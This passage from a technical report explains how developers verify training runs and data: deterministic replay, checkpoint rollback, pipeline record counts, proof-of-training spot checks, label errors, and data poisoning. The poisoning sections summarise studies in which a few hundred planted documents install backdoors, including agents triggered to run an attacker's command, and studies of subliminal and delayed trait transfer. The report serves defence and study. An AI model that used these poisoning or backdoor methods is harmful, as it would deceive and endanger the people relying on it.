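| Backward pass | Miss it | Mostly misses it | Catch it in covered multiplications | Catches it if large |
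| Averaging, with different results on different replicas | Catch it | Misses it | Miss it | May catch it if large |
| Averaging, with the same wrong result everywhere | Miss it | Misses it | Miss it | Catches it if large |
| Update on one replica | Catch it | Misses it | Catch it only in covered multiplications | Misses it at first |

### Making training repeatable

Hashes and repeated calculations are useful only if healthy hardware gives the same result every time. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this because rounding depends on the order of operations, which also kept Li from reproducing Pythia's weights exactly. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice to 256 leaves 256, while adding the two 1s first gives 258. GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change from run to run.

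Deterministic training does arithmetic in a fixed order. It still shuffles the data and uses random numbers, but records how it generated both so that a later run can repeat them. Zheng and colleagues turned off the features that choose the fastest method while the program runs, fixed the order in which machines combine their results, and rewrote some operations that had no repeatable version.

The measured time per step differed by less than 0.01%, and debugging time fell by 70%. Those figures don't include the work of rewriting the operations, and a company with less control over its software might have to accept slower versions of them.

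Repeatability also depends on the number of machines. When Zheng and colleagues ran the same job on 64 and 128 healthy GPUs, the losses differed more than they did between 64 healthy GPUs and 64 that included a faulty one. A replay on a smaller cluster is therefore useful only if it divides and combines the work in the same way as the original run.

Detailed checking can also hide a fault, so a machine that passes a slowed-down replay may still be defective. When Zheng and colleagues added instructions to record intermediate results on two defective GPUs, error rates fell, probably because the instructions changed the timing. Ma and colleagues saw the same effect on a machine that made errors at every step under light checking but only rarely under heavy checking.

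### Going back after a fault

An error is easiest to fix if it is caught before the weight update, because the program can then discard the gradient and repeat the step, preferably on other hardware, without affecting any checkpoint. If the error has already reached the weights, the developer has to find a checkpoint from before the error. The last checkpoint before a jump in the loss may be too late, because Zheng and colleagues found that wrong values appear in the tensors well before the loss changes.

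They estimated the cost for faults of different frequency, where the frequency is the chance that the fault visibly affects the loss. The last two columns give the cost as a share of the whole training run:

| Frequency | Steps until the fault shows | Corrupt checkpoints | Retraining | Finding the GPU by ordinary replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 1 | At most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 1% | About 100 | About 1 | 0.11% | 2.9% |
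| 0.01% | About 10,000 | 10 or more | 1.51% | 290% |

Finding the GPU responsible for a rare fault takes far more resources than repeating the lost training, so Zheng and colleagues first remove a whole group of suspect machines and look for the exact GPU later.

Deterministic training also lets developers test whether a checkpoint is correct. Healthy machines start from a trusted checkpoint and repeat the steps up to the next one with the same data and settings. If the new weights have the same hash as the saved ones, the saved checkpoint is correct, and the machines can move on to the next interval. At the first mismatch, the developer can resume training from the newly computed weights. Checking every interval this way would double the computation needed for training, so it makes most sense after an alarm.

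A rollback then consists of these steps:

1. Stop the run and any job that deletes old checkpoints.
2. Save the logs, the random seeds and the data order, so that a replay can reproduce the fault.
3. Remove the suspect machines.
4. Choose the latest checkpoint that a replay has confirmed, or one from well before the first sign of trouble.
5. Check its hash, then load both the weights and the optimizer state on healthy machines.
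6. Mark the later checkpoints as suspect in the manifest, since their hashes will still match.

The fifth step matters because the optimizer remembers bad gradients. AdamW keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, and typically gives each new value a share of 0.001. Without clipping, a gradient a million times its usual size raises this average by a factor of about

0.001 × (10⁶)² = 10⁹

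AdamW divides each weight's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. If an error makes that average about a billion times too large, updates to the weight become about 32,000 times smaller. The average then falls by only 0.1% per step and takes about 20,000 steps to return to normal. If the weights were restored but the optimizer state was not, that weight would barely change during most of those steps.

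The hash check in the same step matters even more if one replica loads the checkpoint and sends it to the rest, as Poolside's system does to avoid overloading its storage. An error in that one read would reach every replica, and comparing them afterwards would show no difference.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint isn't always worthwhile. Poolside kept training after it isolated its bad machine, and Ma and colleagues' results suggest that small errors often do no more harm than a different shuffle of the data. Continuing is reasonable if the loss has recovered, the optimizer state looks normal and the model does well on tests. Going back is safer if the loss jumped near the end of training, when the model has few steps left to recover, or if others will rely on the checkpoints as an exact record of the run.

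## Checking the processing that produces training data

Replaying every training step checks the arithmetic but not the data. The replay uses the same data as the original run, so it can produce exactly the same weights even if the programs that prepared the data damaged some of the text.

A corpus passes through a chain of such programs, called a pipeline. A parser extracts text from web pages and PDF files, other programs remove duplicates and low-quality documents, a tokenizer turns the text into numbers, and a loader shuffles the results and feeds them to the model. Any of these programs can introduce a content error. The parser may drop every formula from a physics paper. A program that reads text with the wrong character encoding turns "café" into "cafÃ©". If one line is missing from a file of labels, every later label moves to the wrong row. As with wrong arithmetic, a hash of the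 output cannot catch the error, because the pipeline computes the hash after the error has occurred.

### Faults in real pipelines

Marin, a Stanford project that develops language models in the open, found two such faults in its 32-billion-parameter model. It found both during the cooldown, the last phase of training, in which developers shrink the weight updates and add higher-quality data.

The first fault involved GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems. A bundle of math data included GSM8K's test questions in a file called test.json. The team changed its preprocessing to drop that file, but the cluster had already cached the earlier output, and the cooldown used the cached version. With the standard prompt format, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model, although leaked test questions normally raise a score. It did much better with the format used in the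 leaked questions. The team concluded that the model had learned to assign very low probability to the calculation tags in the standard format.

The second fault was a poor shuffle. To avoid storing a long list of positions, the loader computed which record to read at position x as

p(x) = (a × x + b) mod N

where N is the number of records and a shares no factor with N. With N = 10, a = 3 and b = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7, which looks reasonably mixed. With a = 1 it is the original order, and with a = 9 it is almost the original order backwards. If a is very small or very large compared with N, similar records that sit together in the files also reach the model together. Near step 190,000 the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on separate validation text didn't change. Nobody had changed the mix of data, so the team suspected the order.

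Marin discarded that cooldown, which had taken 32,000 steps and about 1.07 trillion tokens, equal to a sixth of the final model's token count. It then repeated the cooldown with a better shuffle and different math data, and Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes the second attempt as smooth. The GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%, though the new math data probably explain part of the gain.

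*The Smol Training Playbook*, Hugging Face's account of building its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, describes a less damaging fault. Chat models learn to follow a system message, a text at the start of a conversation that sets the model's role. A bug in the processing code replaced this message with an empty value in every fine-tuning example. Benchmark scores looked fine, and fixing the bug didn't change them. The engineers noticed the bug only when they asked the model to talk like a pirate and it didn't. The bug wasted little computing time because they were still doing trial runs of 30 to 90 minutes on one machine.

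Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often obeyed system messages that asked for harmful behaviour, such as acting as a shopping assistant for illegal drugs. While investigating, Anthropic found that it had left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system messages, according to its system card as quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*. Fortune (2025) reports that restoring the dataset largely solved the problem.

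In all of these cases, developers noticed the fault through the training loss or the model's behaviour, after they had trained on the data. They could have run several checks on the data before training, most of which do not need a correct copy for comparison.

### Counting records at every step

Each step of a pipeline should account for every record it receives:

records in = records out + records removed + records that failed

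A program should check this balance for each language and source as well as in total. In the following invented example, a quality filter normally removes 10% of the documents it receives, but a bug makes it reject everything in Greek:

| | Documents in | Removed as duplicates | Removed by the quality filter | Documents out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900,000 | 90,000 | 81,000 | 729,000 |
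| Greek | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 | 0 |
| Other | 90,000 | 9,000 | 8,100 | 72,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 99,500 | 98,600 | 801,900 |

The totals balance, and the filter removed about 11% instead of 10%, which few people would question. The Greek row makes the fault obvious.

Counting documents alone would miss the parser that drops formulas, because the number of documents stays the same while the number of characters falls. A dataset's share of a mixture can also vary widely with the unit counted. In one of Hugging Face's fine-tuning mixtures, a dataset of long reasoning examples supplied about 1% of the examples but 11% of the tokens.

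Comparing the counts with the plan catches other mistakes. *RSI-Prime* (2026), a paper on training AI models to train other models, describes cases where an AI agent built a dataset that didn't match the agent's own plan. One filter excluded most of the intended source, one mixture didn't have the planned ratio of 55 to 45, and one job covered only one of several planned groups of instructions. Planned and actual counts would differ in all three cases. They would also have differed for Anthropic's missing dataset, as long as the plan was separate from the configuration file that left the dataset out.

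Records also need to be counted in the loader. TinyLlama, an earlier open model, had a shuffling bug that kept about 35% of the data from loading correctly and may have repeated other data within an epoch. The developers stopped the run, fixed the code and continued from the checkpoint at one trillion tokens. If a loader logs the identifier of each record it reads, the number of distinct identifiers after one epoch should equal the number of records. It also helps to plot tokens per batch. Guide Labs' *Making a Dataloader for Scale and Flexibility Without Compromises*, written to present the company's own loader, shows that a rival loader's tokens per batch dropped suddenly after the first epoch on several machines.

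None of these counts would detect Marin's faulty shuffle, because the formula uses every record exactly once. Detecting it requires checking how records are grouped. If a website supplies 10% of the records, a well-mixed batch of 8,192 should contain about 819 of them, with a standard deviation of 27, so a batch with 2,000 would be a clear warning. Marin's loader already fixed each dataset's share of the mixture, so the clusters were probably within datasets and detectable only by counting records in finer groups, such as websites or topics.

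### Rules, round trips and planted records

A schema lists the fields each record must have and their types. Developers can add rules about ranges, allowed values, and relations between fields, such as that a document must end after it begins. Checking every record against these rules takes little compute, but the rules have to be specific. A general schema would have accepted Hugging Face's empty system messages, since many ordinary conversations don't have one. Developers could have caught the bug with a rule that every example in SystemChats, a dataset that teaches the model to play roles, must have a non-empty system message.

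Row identifiers also need checking before they are used to remove duplicates. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) reports that two phases of data collection reused the same identifiers, so removing duplicates by identifier could have deleted distinct experiments. The researchers used a hash of each experiment's settings instead.

Rules can't catch a wrong value that looks valid. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software, and reports an example involving the weights of gpt-oss-20b. A loading program swapped the rows and columns of one matrix in each of 32 parts of the model. The matrices were square, so their shape was still correct. The run started with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, and the loss then fell as if nothing were wrong. Similarly, labels that have shifted by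 one row pass a schema check because each value still looks valid.

A round trip tests a conversion by reversing it. For a tokenizer,

decode(encode(text)) = text

should hold for every document. If it doesn't, the tokenizer has lost or changed some characters. Some tokenizers standardize text on purpose, for example by merging the two encodings of é, and then the comparison should use the standardized text. A round trip can't find damage from earlier steps. "cafÃ©" comes back as "cafÃ©", so the developer has to search for such sequences separately.

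Planted records cover more of the pipeline. The developer adds a few inputs whose correct outcome is known, then checks them after each step. Useful ones include a page with a formula, a page in Greek, the word "café", two identical documents, and a benchmark question that a filter should remove. For labels, the developer can put unmistakable examples near the start and end of the file. If a label between them goes missing, the later labels shift by one, and the planted example near the end gets its neighbour's label. The error won't show if both have the same label, as most neighbours do in a file sorted by class, so the planted example needs a label that occurs nowhere near it.

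Planted records could also show whether data reach a program that shouldn't receive them. Developers usually keep a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, from the program that scores its answers, so the model doesn't learn to write reasoning that merely looks good. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of these chains to the scoring program. The error affected three Claude models and went unnoticed for a long time. A simple test would be to plant a unique string in the reasoning and search for it in the scoring program's input.

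A check can have bugs too. Where rounding tolerances might hide a fault, Wen and colleagues inject that fault into a copy of the input, and the check passes only if it detects it. If a comparison can't finish, Plumbline reports the result as inconclusive. A data pipeline should also report unfinished checks as inconclusive, because otherwise a validation job that crashes without reporting errors looks the same as one that found none.

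### Comparing one version with the last

When a pipeline runs again on new or updated sources, its output should resemble the previous version. A program can compare the two versions on the share of each language, document lengths, the duplicate rate, the share of empty fields and the frequency of characters such as "=" or "∑". These characters would become much less frequent if a parser began to drop formulas.

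Ordinary significance tests are little use here because corpora are so large. If 1% of a million documents are Greek, the standard error of that share is 0.01 percentage points. A fall from 1% to 0.9% is therefore ten standard errors, but it could happen because a few Greek websites closed. A more useful alarm threshold is based on how much the share changed between earlier versions that people had checked. The threshold should also apply to relative change, because losing all the Greek documents would shift the overall distribution by only one percentage point.

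This comparison works best for new faults. If the parser has always dropped formulas, both versions lack them and the comparison finds no difference.

### Reading a random sample

A person can recognize faults that nobody wrote a rule for. If a share p of the records is faulty, the chance of finding no fault in n random records is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of records are faulty, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains no faults is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Someone who checks 300 records and finds nothing wrong can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n for n clean records, so 3,000 clean records lower it to 0.1%. One fault among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

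One percent of 10 billion documents is 100 million documents, so a clean sample still leaves room for a lot of damage. The limit also depends on how the reader works:

- The records must come from the whole corpus at random. The first 300 records of one shard may share a source, and a fault elsewhere won't appear among them.
- The reader must recognize the fault. If readers notice only half of the faults, the limit doubles to 2%. A missing formula is easy to overlook unless the original page is next to the extracted text.
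- Small groups need their own samples. If 0.1% of a corpus is Basque, 300 random documents will usually contain no Basque at all, and the sample says almost nothing about that language.

Reading the model's output is a useful additional check. While working on an earlier model, Hugging Face's engineers found that a seemingly good dataset made the model answer "How are you?" with equations.

### Building the data a second time

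If no correct copy exists, a developer can sometimes make one by repeating the work. A deterministic rebuild runs the same code on the same sources and compares the hashes of the results. To get identical files, the developer has to use the same software versions, random seeds and record order in both runs, remove timestamps, and save the downloaded pages so that the second run doesn't fetch newer ones.

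A mismatch can reveal a processor error, a file that failed to load, or an unrecorded input, such as Marin's stale cache. A rebuild from the raw sources with every cache empty would have left out test.json, so its hash would have differed from the cached data's hash. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, explain that the project publishes its code and data as well as its models, so outsiders can attempt such a rebuild.

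Rebuilding a random 1% of the shards takes far less compute than rebuilding them all, and it works for steps that process each document separately. Deduplication is harder to test this way because whether a document stays depends on the rest of the corpus.

Rebuilding the data with the same code repeats every bug in that code. To find those bugs, the developer needs to run a second implementation, such as a different parser, and inspect the documents on which the two disagree. For chat data, Plumbline's data check runs every row through the training software and compares the tokens with those produced by the model publisher's official template and tokenizer. It also compares the loss mask, which selects the tokens that the model learns to produce.

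In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues tested five models with three training programs, though not in every combination, and found 61 problems. Twelve concerned tokens or loss masks, and 11 of those were silent, meaning training continued without an error and the loss kept falling. In one, the mask for GLM-5.3-Flash skipped the end-of-reply token, so training never taught the model when to stop. A round trip through the tokenizer would have missed this because the text was intact. The data check runs on ordinary processors and found the 11 silent faults before any training.

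The second implementation must not share code with the first, because both could then have the same bug. Wen and colleagues note that one of their other checks can't find a bug in the reference code if the training program uses that code too. Similarly, two parsers built on the same PDF library could drop the same formulas.

### Tracing a token to its source

When one of these checks finds a bad record, the developer has to find which step caused it and what else that step damaged. Poolside gives every run an identifier and registers its inputs and outputs with their dependencies. Its engineers can trace a token in a finished shard back through deduplication, filtering and any rewriting by a model to the source document. They can also trace a checkpoint back to the run that produced it.

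Each record can carry an identifier instead of its whole history, with a separate table listing the code version and settings of each step. At 16 bytes each, identifiers for 10 billion documents take up 160 gigabytes. The deduplication program should also record which copies it merged, because otherwise tracing a document's history may lead to a copy that no longer exists.

*No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on a 30-billion-parameter model, describes how such tracing works in practice. The corpus had 1,053 subsets from six pipelines with more than 30 processing stages. During two pilot runs, the model gave several strange answers:

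| Prompt | What the model wrote | Cause in the data |
|---|---|---|
| The word "deepseek" | What looked like a secret access key, then the same network settings over and over | Configuration files that the code pipeline hadn't cleaned properly |
| A request for a dinner recommendation | A multiple-choice question about whether a sentence makes sense | Poorly filtered synthetic questions in an open dataset |
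| A heading that announced a new example | An endless series of nearly identical division problems | A prompt for synthetic data that produced too little variety |

AI agents wrote a detector for each pattern and searched all the subsets for matches. They then inspected the intermediate files of the suspect pipelines until they found the stage responsible. People decided which cases to investigate first and approved the repairs.

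Lineage also depends on an accurate record of the training order. In the same project, the loader changed the order of the data when a run resumed with a different number of parallel groups of machines. Wen and colleagues found cases where a resumed run restored the wrong position in the data. In either case, a log computed from the planned order would list the wrong records for a given step, so the loader should log the records it actually reads.

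### Re-running random parts of training

Repeating a sample of the computation can also test whether a model was trained on the stated data. Someone outside the company that trained it may want evidence, but repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves checkpoints and a list of the data used between them, and a verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints. Later researchers showed how to construct false records that pass this check using less computation than honest training requires.

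Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a related method, proof-of-training-data, in 2023. It adds a test based on memorization, which takes less compute because it requires only running the model. A checkpoint should predict the data it has just trained on slightly better than similar data it hasn't trained on. The training-order test that exposed the Pythia dataset mix-up relies on much the same effect.

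Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, combine random re-execution with a public record:

1. The trainer publishes the dataset, model design, settings and procedure before training.
2. The trainer divides the run into segments, of 50 steps in their experiments, and saves the weights at both ends of each, along with the optimizer state and the batches used.
3. After each epoch, the trainer commits to its checkpoints by publishing the root of a Merkle tree built from them.
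4. The verifier draws k segments at random, using a random value that didn't exist when the trainer made the commitment.
5. The verifier repeats those segments and compares the results.

If w is the starting point, w′ the saved result and ŵ the verifier's result, the error is

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

For an honestly trained segment, the value differs from 0 only by rounding error. If the trainer skipped the work and saved the same weights twice, w′ = w and the value is exactly 1.

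If a share s of the segments is false, the chance that k random checks miss all of them is at most (1 − s)ᵏ, the same formula as for reading a sample of records:

| Share of false segments | 10 checks | 29 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 |
| 10% | 35% | 4.7% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 90% | 75% | 37% |
| One segment in 1,000 | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Random checks are therefore likely to catch a trainer who skipped a tenth of the work, but will probably miss one who altered a single segment, for instance to plant a hidden behaviour.

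Nguyen and colleagues tested this on small models with up to 500,000 parameters, using ten checks per run. When 10% of a run was false, between 31% and 49% of the runs passed, depending on the type of model. When half was false, none passed. Ten random checks would all miss a false 10% about 35% of the time, and most of the excess over that was due to chance. But one run passed even though the verifier checked a partly false segment, because 35 of the segment's 50 steps were genuine and its error of 0.58 was within the tolerance of 0.65. Rounding makes a tolerance that loose necessary on some hardware. If training were deterministic, the verifier could require an exact match.

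Detectors based on gradient statistics were meant to spot false runs without repeating any work. In tests, none did much better than random guessing when the trainer copied statistics from a genuine part of the run and added a little noise.

The draws have to stay secret until the trainer has committed the whole run. If the verifier reveals them one epoch at a time, a trainer who has seen all ten draws knows that nobody will check the rest. Each segment must also start from the weights at which the previous one ended, and the last must end at the published model. Otherwise a trainer could submit honest segments from one run and the weights of another. SciCheck as described doesn't enforce this, though Nguyen and colleagues say that comparing the committed hashes would be enough.

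Repeating ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. The full procedure required 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources of training, mainly because the verifier also trained a reference model. That would be infeasible for a large language model, but spot checks alone might be practical.

The verifier reruns each training segment on the published dataset, so every run with altered labels failed verification in the experiments. If a parser dropped formulas before the trainer published the dataset, every segment would still pass.

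### When experts disagree about the label

Labels are the hardest part of a dataset to check, because the correct value is often a matter of human judgment. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined the test sets of ten widely used datasets. The researchers trained a model on part of the data and flagged examples in the rest whose labels differed from the model's confident predictions. Human reviewers confirmed errors in about half of the flagged examples. The paper estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

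This method would quickly expose labels that had shifted by one row in a shuffled file. With ten equally common classes, about 90% of the shifted labels would be wrong, and the model's predictions would match the labels no better than chance. The method is less reliable for scattered errors. Reviewers rejected half of the flags, so deleting every flagged example would also remove many that are unusual but correct.

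Benchmarks for language models have similar problems. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues had experts recheck 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.5% of its questions contain an error, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. Some questions had the wrong answer marked as correct, and others were unclear or had several correct answers.

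Reviewers can't always settle the answers to questions at the limit of human knowledge. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very difficult questions written by specialists. In 2025, the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the benchmark's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. The exam's creators had experts review a subset of its biology, chemistry and health questions, and found disagreement on about 18%.

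Raw agreement between reviewers can also be misleading. Suppose that two people each label 90% of comments as harmless and agree on 90% of all comments. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

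A developer who stores only the majority label loses any record that the reviewers disagreed. Keeping each reviewer's judgment and the instructions they followed allows a later check to distinguish labels entered wrongly from questions on which competent people differ. The developer can correct the wrong labels. For a disputed question, the developer can leave the example out, train on the whole spread of answers, or rewrite the question so that it has one answer.

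## Corrupted training data that looks legitimate

Reviewers who disagree about a label can see what they disagree about, but an attacker who plants documents in a training corpus tries to give reviewers no reason for suspicion. For instance, the attacker might publish a false claim about a vaccine in fluent prose on an ordinary website.

The comparison with disks doesn't hold here. Such a page passes every checksum because it has never changed, but the developer should never have accepted it. The developer has no earlier, correct version to compare it with and can judge it only by its content or origin, and judging by content has a mathematical limit.

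### The limit on testing one document at a time

Suppose that a test reads one document and either flags it or lets it pass. The detection rate is the share of poisoned documents it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean documents it flags. If P(x) is the probability of document x among the poisoned documents and C(x) its probability among the clean ones, then for every possible test

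detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ ½ Σ |P(x) − C(x)|

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no document could come from both.

In an invented example, a test can see only what kind of document it has:

| Kind of document | Share of clean documents | Share of poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 50% | 40% |
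| News article | 30% | 30% |
| Software manual | 15% | 18% |
| Programmer's change note | 5% | 12% |

The distance is ½ × (10 + 0 + 3 + 7) = 10 percentage points. The best rule flags every kind of document that is more common among the poisoned documents than the clean ones, here manuals and change notes. It catches 30% of the poisoned documents and flags 20% of the clean ones, a difference of 10 points. Flagging only change notes gives 12 − 5 = 7 points, and flagging everything gives 0. No program with the same information can do better, because the rule already includes every kind that adds to the difference.

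Real documents carry far more information than just their kind, so the true distance between poisoned and ordinary documents is larger. Nobody can calculate it, because nobody knows how the next attacker will write. But it shrinks as poisoned documents become more like ordinary ones, and no improvement in the test can make up for that.

The limit is looser for groups. If an account's documents are either all poisoned or all clean, a test can examine n of them together, and for independent documents the limit rises to at most

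1 − (1 − distance)ⁿ

This is 92% with a distance of only 0.01 and 250 documents. The developer can use it only if they know which documents came from the same author.

Poisoned documents are also so rare that even an excellent test would mostly flag clean ones. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a test has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. It would flag about 247 poisoned documents and 10 million clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 40,000 would be poisoned. Reading them all at a minute each would take one person more than 80 working years. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in four million.

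The developer could delete everything the test flagged without reading it. That would remove 1% of the corpus and leave two or three poisoned documents, so the attacker would have to plant about 25,000 to get 250 past the test. A test this good would be worth running, even though it couldn't show whether an attack had taken place. A real filter's usefulness depends on how far it falls short of these rates and on how few documents an attacker needs.

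### How few documents can be enough

The best-known experiment on this question came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scaled the amount of training text with model size, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They chose a low-stakes backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a certain phrase.

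The backdoor failed in every model with 100 poisoned documents but worked in every model with 250. At 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means visible damage. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's, so the attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data. In the noise experiments by Ru and colleagues, random tokens did little harm even at about 5% of the data, roughly 30,000 times the poisoned share for the largest model.

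Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an already trained 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

However, gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the study didn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

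Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text that included poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if the agent issued the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts.

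When about 500,000 short poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text, the attack on the largest agent succeeded on 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request. It succeeded on 10.5% if the trigger was a rare string hidden in text that the agent read. Clean post-training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. Larger models were more vulnerable, with the file path trigger's success rate rising from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as model size increased.

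In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues, yet the effect was far weaker. So 250 documents is not a general threshold. A behaviour that is harder to learn, or that has to survive post-training, seems to need more poisoned data. Even a 1.4% success rate could be useful to an attacker, because people may use an agent many thousands of times a day.

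Ordinary tests gave no warning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3%.

Poisoned data can also teach a model false facts without a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, spread over 2,000 articles. Harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on common medical benchmarks stayed the same. Their remedy, which compares a model's answers with a database of established relations between medical concepts, caught 91.9% of the harmful content. It works because medicine has an independent record of what is correct, which most subjects in a web corpus lack.

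### Whether poison reaches a real corpus

In all of these experiments the researchers put the poison into the corpus themselves. An outside attacker first has to get it there. Buying expired domains is one way, as the split-view attack showed. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined another, which is to post comments on other people's websites. They worked on stored copies of crawled pages and posted nothing. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

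| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when a program extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes the filters for form, language and quality | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus. That is a lot of work for a person but feasible for a program. Poisoning through advertisements didn't work, because the plain text that crawlers extract doesn't include ad text.

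The filters in the third step discard nearly 95% of the pages, but the poison isn't the reason, since pages with their original comments passed only 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. Quality filtering makes an attack harder but does little to separate poisoned pages from clean ones.

Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on comments that favoured one company over a rival. The models picked up the preference, but after fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest kept about 40% of the effect and the larger ones less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size for their backdoors. One possible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning data includes everyday opinions, which can correct a learned preference, but doesn't include the trigger, so fine-tuning doesn't correct the model's response to it.

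### Harmful data with no visible fault

In subliminal learning, the harmful data contain nothing for a reviewer to recognize, whereas a false medical claim is recognizable in principle. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed every response that contained anything other than numbers in the requested format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. When the lists came from a model that the researchers had trained to behave badly, a model fine-tuned on them gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions. Language models failed to find the hidden trait in the data when the researchers asked them to look for it.

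The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and a small change t turns the original into the teacher. For a given input, let the matrix J describe how the model's output responds to small changes in the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by Jt. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's moves its weights in the direction

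s = Jᵀ(Jt)

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

s · t = (Jt) · (Jt) ≥ 0

Because a sum of squares can't be negative, the step moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it was, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Developers who suspect a dataset might train a small test model on it and look for bad behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that such a test can miss a backdoor that becomes active only when clean data is added. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the student responded in German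 to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

They found the same effect in quite different settings:

| Poisoned data | Behaviour they measured when the trigger was present | Poison alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking teacher, Qwen3-8B | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| The same task, Gemma-3-4b | Answers in German | 0% | 98.7% |
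| Outdated names of birds | Writes like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that exploit a flawed grading rule | Gives harmful answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled images of digits | Misreads other digits | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task (continuing a list of numbers) always occurs together with the trigger (the name), so training can attribute the German to either. Suppose the task is the stronger signal, with strength 3 against 1 for the trigger, and a and b are the weights that the model gives them. The poisoned examples require

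3a + b = 1

Training usually favours small weights, and the smallest solution is a = 0.3 for the task and b = 0.1 for the name. On a new task that mentions the name, the model therefore scores only 0.1 for German. The clean examples contain the task without the name or the trait, so they require 3a = 0. Then b must be 1, so the name alone gives German a score of 1.

Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned fairly small models, and the effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison. That condition is easy to meet because a developer who buys one batch of a certain kind of data usually has similar batches. A test result for a batch therefore applies only to the data mixture used in the test.

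### Filters that failed and filters that worked

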